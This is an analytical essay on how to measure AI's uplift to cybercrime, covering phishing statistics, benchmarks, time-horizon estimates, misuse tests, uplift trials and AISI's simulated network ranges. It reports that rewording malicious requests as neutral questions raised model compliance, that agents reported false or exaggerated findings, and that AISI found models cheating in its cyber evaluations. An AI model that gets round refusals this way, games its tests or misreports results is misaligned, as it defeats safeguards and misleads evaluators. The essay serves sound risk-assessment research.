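Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the technology company Cisco, argue more broadly against treating capability scores as measurements of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Evaluators can use a benchmark to identify a hazard and learn something about its frequency, since criminals are more likely to use a model that works. The benchmark does not measure whether criminals will adopt the model or how much damage they would do with it.

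According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, criminals are more likely to adopt a technology if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets, needs little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in more attackers. Most of these factors are relative to what criminals can already do, so assessments of them change when a service is for sale. For example, a model that needs little expertise may not bring in many new attackers if a rented kit needs even less.

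Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their case with earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Researchers have studied these since 2013, and the paper that drew attention to the problem had more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on image classification. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a lack of documented cases in which attackers had used the mathematically optimised versions to cause harm in a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler and cheaper, such as wearing a mask.

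Their own benchmark of 100 prompts shows how much results can depend on phrasing. They wrote each request twice, once stating the malicious purpose and once as a neutral technical question with realistic detail, and tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. The models complied with 64–81% of the openly malicious versions and 90–99% of the neutral ones. The same models complied with only 8–34% of blunt requests from HarmBench, an existing test. A tester who used only blunt requests would therefore have badly overestimated how often the models refuse a more careful criminal.

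Claude answered the neutral questions correctly 55% of the time, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 33%. Part of the grading was an automatic search for expected words, which may have marked some good answers as wrong.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from these assistants to be only moderate, because chatbots sped up known techniques a little but did not greatly reduce costs or let complete novices carry out whole attacks. This was a judgement about the chatbots of 2024, and the benchmark measured neither costs nor adoption. They warned that greater automation could change the answer. Results that Sperisen and colleagues obtained with Claude Code in 2026 suggest that users now need much less knowledge, at least for technical puzzles.

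They recommend that evaluators compare models with the tools criminals already use and report costs alongside success rates. As an example of reporting costs, they cite an analysis by the research organisation METR, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. That ratio is useful if a criminal would otherwise hire someone, but it exaggerates AI's advantage if they would otherwise rent a tool whose developer spreads the cost over thousands of customers. In the worked example, using AI for stage A costs one-twentieth as much as doing it by hand but a quarter as much as buying it.

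One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A capability that criminals have no use for now might become valuable if prices or defences change, so broad testing can give early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers cannot test and defend against everything and need some way to set priorities.

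### Does the phishing argument hold?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. They inferred that writing emails was probably not the bottleneck. Phishing attacks did not surge after ChatGPT appeared, but they did fall when the company Freenom stopped giving away domain names (web addresses).

The first difficulty is that the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counts each unique phishing website as one "attack" (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023*, 2024). Every site needs an address, so a shortage of free domain names would tend to lower the count, while better emails could bring more victims to each site without raising it. This measure was therefore likely to make domain names look more important than writing.

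The size of the fall is also hard to explain by the loss of Freenom's domains alone. APWG counted 1,624,144 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2023 and 999,956 in the third, a drop of 38%. In earlier years, 14% of attacks had used Freenom's domains. If that share still applied and all those attacks stopped, they would explain just over a third of the drop. Freenom's share may have been higher by 2023, but APWG attributed the fall to the closure only "in part". Despite the fall, 2023 was the worst year APWG had recorded, with almost five million attacks.

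Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), a broader count that combines APWG's data with three other sources, found 3% more attacks in the year from May 2023 than in the year before. Interisle, a consulting firm, could not determine why this was the smallest rise since its records began in 2020. Phishers had moved to other cheap or free suppliers of web addresses, and by January 2024 they seemed to have recovered from losing Freenom.

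The purchase baseline also applies when criminals lose a supplier. A criminal who loses a free supplier only has to pay the next cheapest one's price and go to the trouble of switching. The loss of free domain names may have limited phishing for a few months while criminals switched, but it does not seem to have been a lasting bottleneck.

Later data might show whether AI had a delayed effect, but the counts disagree:

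- APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks for the quarter. That is 22% more than the 877,536 that APWG counted in the same quarter of 2024, but still about a third below the peak in early 2023.
- The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which continues Interisle's count, shows attacks more than doubling, from 1.96 million in the year to April 2025 to 4.25 million in the year to April 2026.
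- Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that the security company Zscaler saw phishing fall by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025.
- Complaints to the FBI fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, according to Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*.

Some of the disagreement comes from the way people report phishing. APWG suspected that part of the decline it recorded in 2024 came from email providers making it harder for users to forward suspicious messages. Criminals may also be sending fewer, better-targeted emails. According to Help Net Security's article, the number of blocked emails is "no longer a reliable proxy for phishing risk".

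Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that AI had caused it. Phishing was growing quickly before ChatGPT, and APWG recorded more than 4.7 million attacks in 2022, up from about 2.8 million. A flat count would not rule out an effect either, because the number might have fallen without AI.

Figures on AI use give some support to the alternative explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt it. The *Phishing Trends Report* from Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, puts AI-generated emails at a steady 1–4% of reported threats before a jump to 56% in December 2025 and a fall to 40% in January 2026. If these figures are roughly right, the 2023 counts came too early to test the effect of AI-written phishing. But it is unlikely that thousands of criminals independently started using chatbots in the same month. A large campaign, a popular kit that had added AI or a change in Hoxhunt's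 detection methods would explain the jump more easily. If a kit was responsible, most of these criminals got AI through a seller.

Attack counts also leave out how much victims lose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Strozniak's figures for phishing and similar spoofing average about $1,100 per complaint. This difference shows that changes in the number of phishing sites could be a poor guide to changes in harm. It does not measure AI's effect, because the categories cover different crimes and victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

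The phishing data therefore suggest only that a shortage of cheap, fluent text was not limiting the number of phishing sites, since the availability of such text produced no obvious surge in 2023. The data do not show that domain names were the bottleneck, or that better emails failed to make each site more profitable. They also cannot show how AI has affected phishing since sellers began building it into their kits.

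## What do tests of single tasks show, and what do they leave out?

A controlled test can isolate AI's effect, which crime figures cannot do because too much else changes at the same time. The simplest kind of test gives a model one task, such as finding the weakness in a single website, and records whether the model succeeds.

Tests of single tasks are cheap to run. The AI security company Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act by themselves, on ten tasks for Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. Six tasks cost less than $1 per success, including failed attempts, and three others cost between $1 and $10, so an evaluator can repeat each task many times and rerun all ten on every new model. Trials with people are much slower, and new models can make their results outdated within months, as happened to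 the trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran at RAND.

Single-task tests also show which skills have changed. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set of "Atomic Tasks", each testing one skill. Models scored near zero on the hardest of them until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. A test of whole attacks might have recorded failure throughout and missed the change. Like Google DeepMind's 50 challenges, the tasks are unpublished, which guards against memorised answers. (The improvement was not all due to the models, since Irregular credits part of it to better software around them.)

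Where criminals specialise, one task may be most of somebody's job. A programmer who writes code for a gang doesn't choose the victims or move the money, so a coding test can cover much of what the gang pays the programmer for. But it will miss other work, such as keeping the product updated and winning buyers' trust, which the sellers that Jeannot and colleagues studied also had to do. A test that ends at the first success shows only that a model could have made the product once.

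### Measuring tasks by human time

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, tried to solve this by expressing AI ability in hours of human work. It took the method from METR, which developed it for software engineering.

Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped estimate how long each would take an expert. The researchers fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate fell as tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve shows it succeeding half the time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the best models in early 2026 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest open-weight model in the study, which anyone can download and run, was 5.7 months behind.

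A three-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. The figure also depends heavily on the test's settings. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of two million. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work, which put the best models of June 2025 at only six minutes. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would have raised that to about 16 minutes, so most of the jump to three hours must have come from changes in the tasks, the time estimates or the way Lyptus ran the models. Trends within one study are more informative than the number of hours.

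The time a task takes a human seems to be a reasonable measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 software tasks and finds that human time tracks difficulty well overall, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports newer figures and uses a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat that trend by so much that the test could barely measure them. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimated at eight hours or more. Without the token limit,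 success rates were too high for AISI to calculate the 80% task length at all.

Hours of expert work, like METR's cost comparison, overstate what AI saves a criminal who would otherwise buy a shared product. If a seller spends three hours building a product and sells it to a thousand customers, each customer's share of the labour is about eleven seconds.

### Without a defined target

The ten tasks in the Wiz and Irregular study resembled real weaknesses in company websites. An experienced human tester solved them all beforehand to check that they were fair. Irregular then tested three leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave each model one website at a time and told it to find the weakness and retrieve a hidden string. All three models solved the same nine tasks.

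The researchers then gave the agents the web domain that hosted all the tasks and let them decide where to look. The agents no longer found all nine weaknesses, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still less than $10. They jumped from place to place without looking closely at any of them, whereas the human tester had concentrated on promising signs.

The open-ended version was still easier than choosing a victim in real life. The domain was certain to contain weaknesses, and the agents knew they had succeeded when they found the hidden strings. Irregular found that without such a signal, agents tended to report false discoveries and exaggerate unimportant ones. A criminal would have to pay to check those reports, and Irregular's cost figures also leave out building the agent and paying a person to supervise it.

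Irregular lists the bug bounties that companies paid for seven of the real weaknesses behind the solved tasks. They ranged from $2,000 to $27,500, thousands of times the cost of the AI runs. These bounties are not a clean purchase baseline, because they also pay for finding out which company has a weakness, including the hours spent on companies where the search fails.

A test that supplies clean and correct inputs won't show how well a model copes with bad ones. This matters because a criminal who buys one stage of an attack starts from someone else's partial results. In one real incident, Wiz had detected suspicious activity on a customer's system, and the researchers asked an agent to find out how the intruder had got in. They gave it three leads from an earlier scan. The agent took about 500 actions in an hour, all centred on those leads, and found nothing. A human investigator who started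 again with a wider search found the cause in about five minutes. This is only one case, and the human had watched the agent fail first.

Single-task tests also tend to stop before anyone makes money. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measured how well AI could construct exploits. On the anonymous marketplaces that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, exploits brought in only about 0.2% of the minimum revenue from sales to other criminals, far less than cash-out. Revenue on those sites is a poor measure of how much each skill matters, since rare exploits sell privately. Still, evaluators have repeatedly tested exploit construction but have hardly tested the work of turning a crime into income.

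### Why stage scores cannot simply be multiplied

One way to estimate a model's chance of completing a whole attack is to test each stage separately and multiply the success rates. This assumes that the stages are independent. If a model succeeds at each of five stages 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The stages of a real attack are not independent, because a badly defended victim is likely to make all of them easier. If a model scores 90% on each of five stages, the whole attack could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if each stage fails against a different 10% of victims, to 90%, if every stage fails against the same 10%. This range assumes that the model does as well in the middle of an attack as in a separate test, which the Wiz incident gives some reason to doubt.

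A second, independent attempt at each stage would raise the model's success rate per stage from 90% to 99%, and its rate for the whole attack to about 95%. Agents solved nine of Irregular's ten tasks, but they solved three of those nine in only 30–60% of runs. At 30%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, so Irregular counted those tasks as solved. Repeated runs never solved the tenth task. In a real attack, however, a failure may alert the victim and rule out another attempt.

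Buying a stage can change a criminal's chance of success more than retrying it. If the model always fails at one of the five stages, multiplying the success rates gives zero, and an evaluator might conclude that the model poses no threat. But a criminal who buys that stage from a reliable seller and uses the model for the other four has about a 66% chance of success, still assuming independence. If half the sellers are cheats and the criminal can afford only one purchase, the chance falls to 33%, though the model's score is the same in all three cases.

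Small differences in reliability also compound over long attacks. A model that succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 98% of the time completes all of them 52% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes them 97% of the time. A test of six long tasks, each with the same success rate as a single step, is unlikely to distinguish the two models, since both would usually get a perfect score.

AISI's results fit this pattern. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the six longest single tasks, but a newer version completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version completed the seven-step attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10 attempts, so the number of steps doesn't reliably predict success either.

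### A fraud test in six stages

Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tried to cover more of a crime without carrying one out. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* tested models in conversations about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching targets, faking identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. Each conversation had twelve prompts, two per stage, with versions written for an unskilled individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. They tested 14 models in 1,674 different conversations, a total of 20,088 prompts, and ran each conversation five times.

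Experts from law enforcement and government helped write two six-point scales for scoring the responses. One measured actionability, meaning how close a response came to something a criminal could use. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, ready-to-use material 4, and a tool that could work almost by itself 6. The other scale measured how much a response improved on an ordinary web search. GPT-4.1 scored the responses. Its agreement with the experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts.

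On actionability, 88.5% of all responses scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. For two "uncensored" open-weight models, which other developers had retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more on actionability.

One of the uncensored models was a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. When the prompts hid their criminal purpose, its average actionability was 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model. The scores therefore reflect willingness to help at least as much as ability. Because criminals can choose which model to use, the score of the most helpful model is more useful than an average over 14 models for estimating what they could get. Both uncensored models in the test were small, so the result is also little evidence of what a large, recent open-weight model without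 safeguards would provide.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes the most useful responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures make it unlikely that the two uncensored models produced most of these responses. They were two of about 30 model set-ups, so if each set-up produced the same number of responses, these two supplied about a quarter of those scoring 4 or more. The rest came from models that nobody had deliberately retrained to be uncensored.

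Mai and colleagues found that the type of criminal made little difference to the scores. This doesn't show that individuals and organised groups gain equally from AI, because the organised group existed only in the wording of the prompts. It had no members who could divide up the work, correct a bad answer or buy what the model refused to supply. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test could not measure recovery from errors. No stage covered moving the money after the victim had paid.

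The test used only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images or video. The researchers also relied on experts' judgement of what people could find through a web search instead of measuring it. Their conclusion that the risk was "relatively minimal" is reasonable for the written advice of most safeguarded models in 2025, but it does not extend to fraud that depends on a convincing face or voice.

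### Teams with and without AI

The *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (March 2026), from the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, compares teams of people with and without AI assistance in a three-day capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in November 2025. The contest had 36 challenges, and the report covers the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

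Hack The Box's headline result is that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of other teams. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a challenge that hardly anyone solved as much weight as an easy one. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time against 20% for the others, and another 5% of the time against 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI-assisted teams have solved only about twice as many challenges. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

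Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so those that had set up AI agents for a contest may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so many of them may have been beginners or people who gave up early. The average ratio was 3.2 overall but 1.69 when comparing the top 5% of AI-assisted teams with the top 5% of human-only teams. Casual entrants may have inflated the overall ratio, or AI may have helped weaker teams most, and the contest results don't distinguish between these explanations. The top 5% of AI-assisted teams also included only six teams.

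The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. That comparison favours the human-only teams because there were eight times as many of them, which gave them more chances at a high top score.

AI made a larger difference to speed. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes this as an increase in output, but Hack The Box calculated it from the median time successful teams took on each challenge. The IT Brief article also reports that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

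A smaller contest suggests why the user matters so much. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 participants an AI assistant during a 24-hour university CTF. Poor prompts and missing context limited teams more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent working on the same challenges without human help would have come second overall, at a cost of about $96. Tests of people using AI can therefore understate what a criminal could get by leaving the work to an agent. Neither contest compared using AI with paying a better player to solve the challenge, which is closer to the choice a customer on a criminal market faces.

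## What do tests of whole attacks show?

An end-to-end test follows an attack from a starting position to a final objective, so evaluators don't have to guess from separate scores whether the steps would work together. The steps often wouldn't, and Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

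Evaluators have run end-to-end tests on people with AI help and on models working alone, with seemingly contradictory results. In a trial that ended in January 2026, chatbots made little measurable difference to whether people could complete an attack. By November, two models were breaking into a well-secured simulated network every time they finished a run. AI improved a great deal in between, but the tests also differed in whether people or models carried out the attack, where it started and what defences it faced.

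### People with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues began their trial at RAND in September 2025. AISI had commissioned it to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

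The trial had three attack chains, each a series of questions. They covered work on networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains in the eight hours they had, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

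AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every step. Sellers can also provide onboarding, since many rented tools come with support. A customer who has already paid for that support would probably gain less from a chatbot's introduction than RAND's novices did. But a chatbot might keep the interest of someone who would otherwise have given up before finding a seller.

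Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it, even though participants were randomly assigned. If AI helps some slower participants finish who would otherwise have failed, they lower the AI group's average speed and make AI's effect on speed look smaller than it is.

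Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at some point, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from models with working safeguards. This is a fair test of an ordinary subscription, but a criminal can instead choose an open-weight model without safeguards and, as AISI points out, run it where nobody can monitor it.

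The larger gain for novices fits other studies in which AI narrowed skill gaps, but the evidence for it here is weak. By contrast, the technology news site SecurityBrief US reported that experienced teams gained more than less-skilled ones in Hack The Box's non-randomised contest.

### What an insignificant result can and cannot rule out

A difference between two groups is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference can fall short of significance because AI has no effect, or because the trial had too few people to detect an effect.

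Suppose that half of RAND's participants were novices, which would put about 39 in each group, and that 30% of those without AI completed the easiest chain, against 48% of those with it. (Only the 18-point gap comes from the trial; the other figures are for illustration.) The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the trial, is:

*√(0.30 × 0.70 / 39 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 39) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points*

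The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +39 points, about two standard errors either side of the result. The data would be consistent with AI slightly lowering the completion rate or more than doubling it.

On these figures, if the true effect were 18 points, a trial of this size would have only about a 38% chance of finding a significant difference. This chance is called the trial's statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 222 novices, more than the total number of people in the trial. The 13-point gap between novices (18) and technical participants (5) is even less certain, because with groups of this size its confidence interval would run from roughly −17 to +43.

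A trial provides even less evidence when hardly anyone succeeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some using AI and others with only the internet. Four people (5.2%) completed the tasks with AI and five (6.6%) without it. One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. The researchers learned more from partial progress, and estimated an 81–96% probability that AI helped people get through the intermediate steps.

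RAND's result for the harder chains still rules out a large effect. If chatbots had enabled half the participants to complete them, nearly 40 people in the AI group would have done so. A rise from 1% to 3%, however, would mean about one completion without AI and two with it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Yet that rise would matter a great deal for a crime that many people attempt. Among 10,000 people, it would mean 300 successes instead of 100.

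### The same challenges with an agent

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

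The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents. A chatbot gives advice that the user has to understand, carry out and report back on, and a novice can go wrong at each step. An agent runs the commands itself and gets the results directly. Because the retest made both changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other evidence suggests that the software around a model can matter a lot. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the rest. A new harness can therefore make a ranking of models outdated, even without a new model.

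The retest had no control group and the researchers operated the agent themselves, so it was not an uplift trial. They concluded that people with no security expertise could now solve these challenges, which assumes that such people can install Claude Code and give it sensible instructions. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some would find this daunting, but expect it to become easier, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. Even if many novices failed at these steps, the difference from the original trial would be large. Almost no one had completed the harder chains without AI, and an agent now completed them every time, so sample size is no longer the main problem.

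RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, more than a month after the agent had solved the same challenges. Such delays are common in research with people, because researchers have to recruit participants, supervise them for hours and analyse the results. But if the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated in February, it would have more than tripled between the start of the trial and its publication.

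Some of the trial's results became outdated faster than others. What people can do without AI changes slowly, so the control group remains a useful comparison for each new agent that evaluators run on the same challenges. A control group that could buy criminal services would become outdated sooner, because sellers adopt AI too. The finding about onboarding probably became outdated fastest, because it describes how people learned from a chatbot, and someone who hands the work to an agent may not need to learn much.

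Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on a different model's progress against the same system, which saved time and money. This is a flaw in a test, because it makes the second model's costs look lower than they would be on a fresh system. In real crime, it would resemble the trade in compromised computers, where one criminal breaks in and another continues the attack, except that nobody has to make a sale. The researchers warn that if a victim only partly repairs the damage from one attack, an agent might exploit what is left faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. They saw a model use another's progress once and did not measure how often agents would manage it.

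### From a 32-step network to Zero Energy

AISI's ranges test models without a human attacker. Its 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The model averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts.

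The next best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. It was one of the models RAND had used to solve its challenges in under an hour each. The two organisations used different software and budgets, but the contrast shows that evaluators use "end-to-end" loosely, both for attacks a model can complete easily and for attacks the same model gets only halfway through.

The results improved quickly over the rest of the year:

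| AISI's report | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
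| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small samples are a problem here, as they are in human trials. If two models each had a 45% success rate, their results over ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the increase from 3 successes to 6 could be luck. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record does not mean it would never fail.

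Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's earlier ranges had a built-in weakness, so success proved that a model could find a weakness when one was certain to exist. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that its chief executive said it had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

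GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Toolmaking is a specialist's job on criminal markets, and a test that supplied all the tools would not have shown that a model could do it.

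AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition concerns money, so a model could be rated "Critical" without being able to run a profitable crime.

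### The conditions behind the results

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public could get from them. Disabling safeguards is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but how well the results represent what a criminal could get depends on whether criminals can get round the safeguards or find an equally capable model without them.

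The second route may not take long. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, by about spring or early summer 2027. This estimate extrapolates from two models, and the gap was wider for most of 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months.

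Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other ways in which it was easier or simpler than a real company:

- One standard protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
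- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.
- It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference between these tests and real attacks. A model that works for 15 hours makes many failed attempts, and in a real company any of them might alert somebody. The earlier ranges didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. But real networks often have old systems and careless users that make them easier to attack, so a realistic version of Zero Energy might not be harder in every respect. AISI also noted that better software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

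Tests from other evaluators also suggest that results on one range may not hold for attacks in general. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success on a set of end-to-end scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run it finished, it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of a separate set that used real software and hardware.

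A success also counts only if the model achieved it in the way the evaluators intended. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through the test may get full marks without having the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. People who build ranges therefore have to check both whether the models succeeded and how they did it.

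### Where the attack starts

AISI intended the models in Zero Energy to break into the company's outward-facing systems first, but a setup error in the network let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once they can reach those systems, but weaker evidence that they could have reached them on their own.

AISI designed its earlier ranges to simulate attacks on small, undefended company networks where the attacker is already inside. This skips the break-in, which might well have stopped someone working alone. But criminals sell each other access to compromised computers, so a test that begins inside the network is fairly realistic for an attacker who buys access.

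A model with a given score can therefore give different criminals very different chances of completing an attack. Suppose a model completes an attack from inside a network 60% of the time, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. A novice who gets inside only 5% of the time would complete the whole attack 3% of the time, but buying access from a reliable seller would raise that to 60%.

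Even this probably assumes better access than a buyer would get. The access in a test works every time and lasts as long as the model needs it, while bought access may stop working at any time and may lead to a company that isn't worth attacking. Nurmi and colleagues found a median asking price of $5 for access to an infected computer, but that was for whatever was in stock, not for a way into a particular company.

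If every run begins inside the network, the test also cannot show whether AI helps people get in. That help may matter little to criminals who already buy access, but it may determine whether those who can't find a trustworthy seller can attack at all.

### One model in place of several specialists

A criminal who buys each stage of an attack from a different specialist has to make the stages work together. Some of this work is hard to buy from strangers because it requires cooperation after the sale. A model that completes a whole attack also connects the stages, so it could provide uplift even if every stage were already for sale.

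An end-to-end test can reveal a benefit that tests of single tasks would miss. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a criminal can buy each from a seller whose work succeeds 90% of the time. The two handovers between stages also succeed 90% of the time each, so the whole attack succeeds 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. A model that manages each stage only 85% of the time, but needs no handovers, completes all three about 61% of the time. The model would do worse than the sellers in a separate test of each stage, yet the criminal would do slightly better by using it. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often real handovers between criminals fail.

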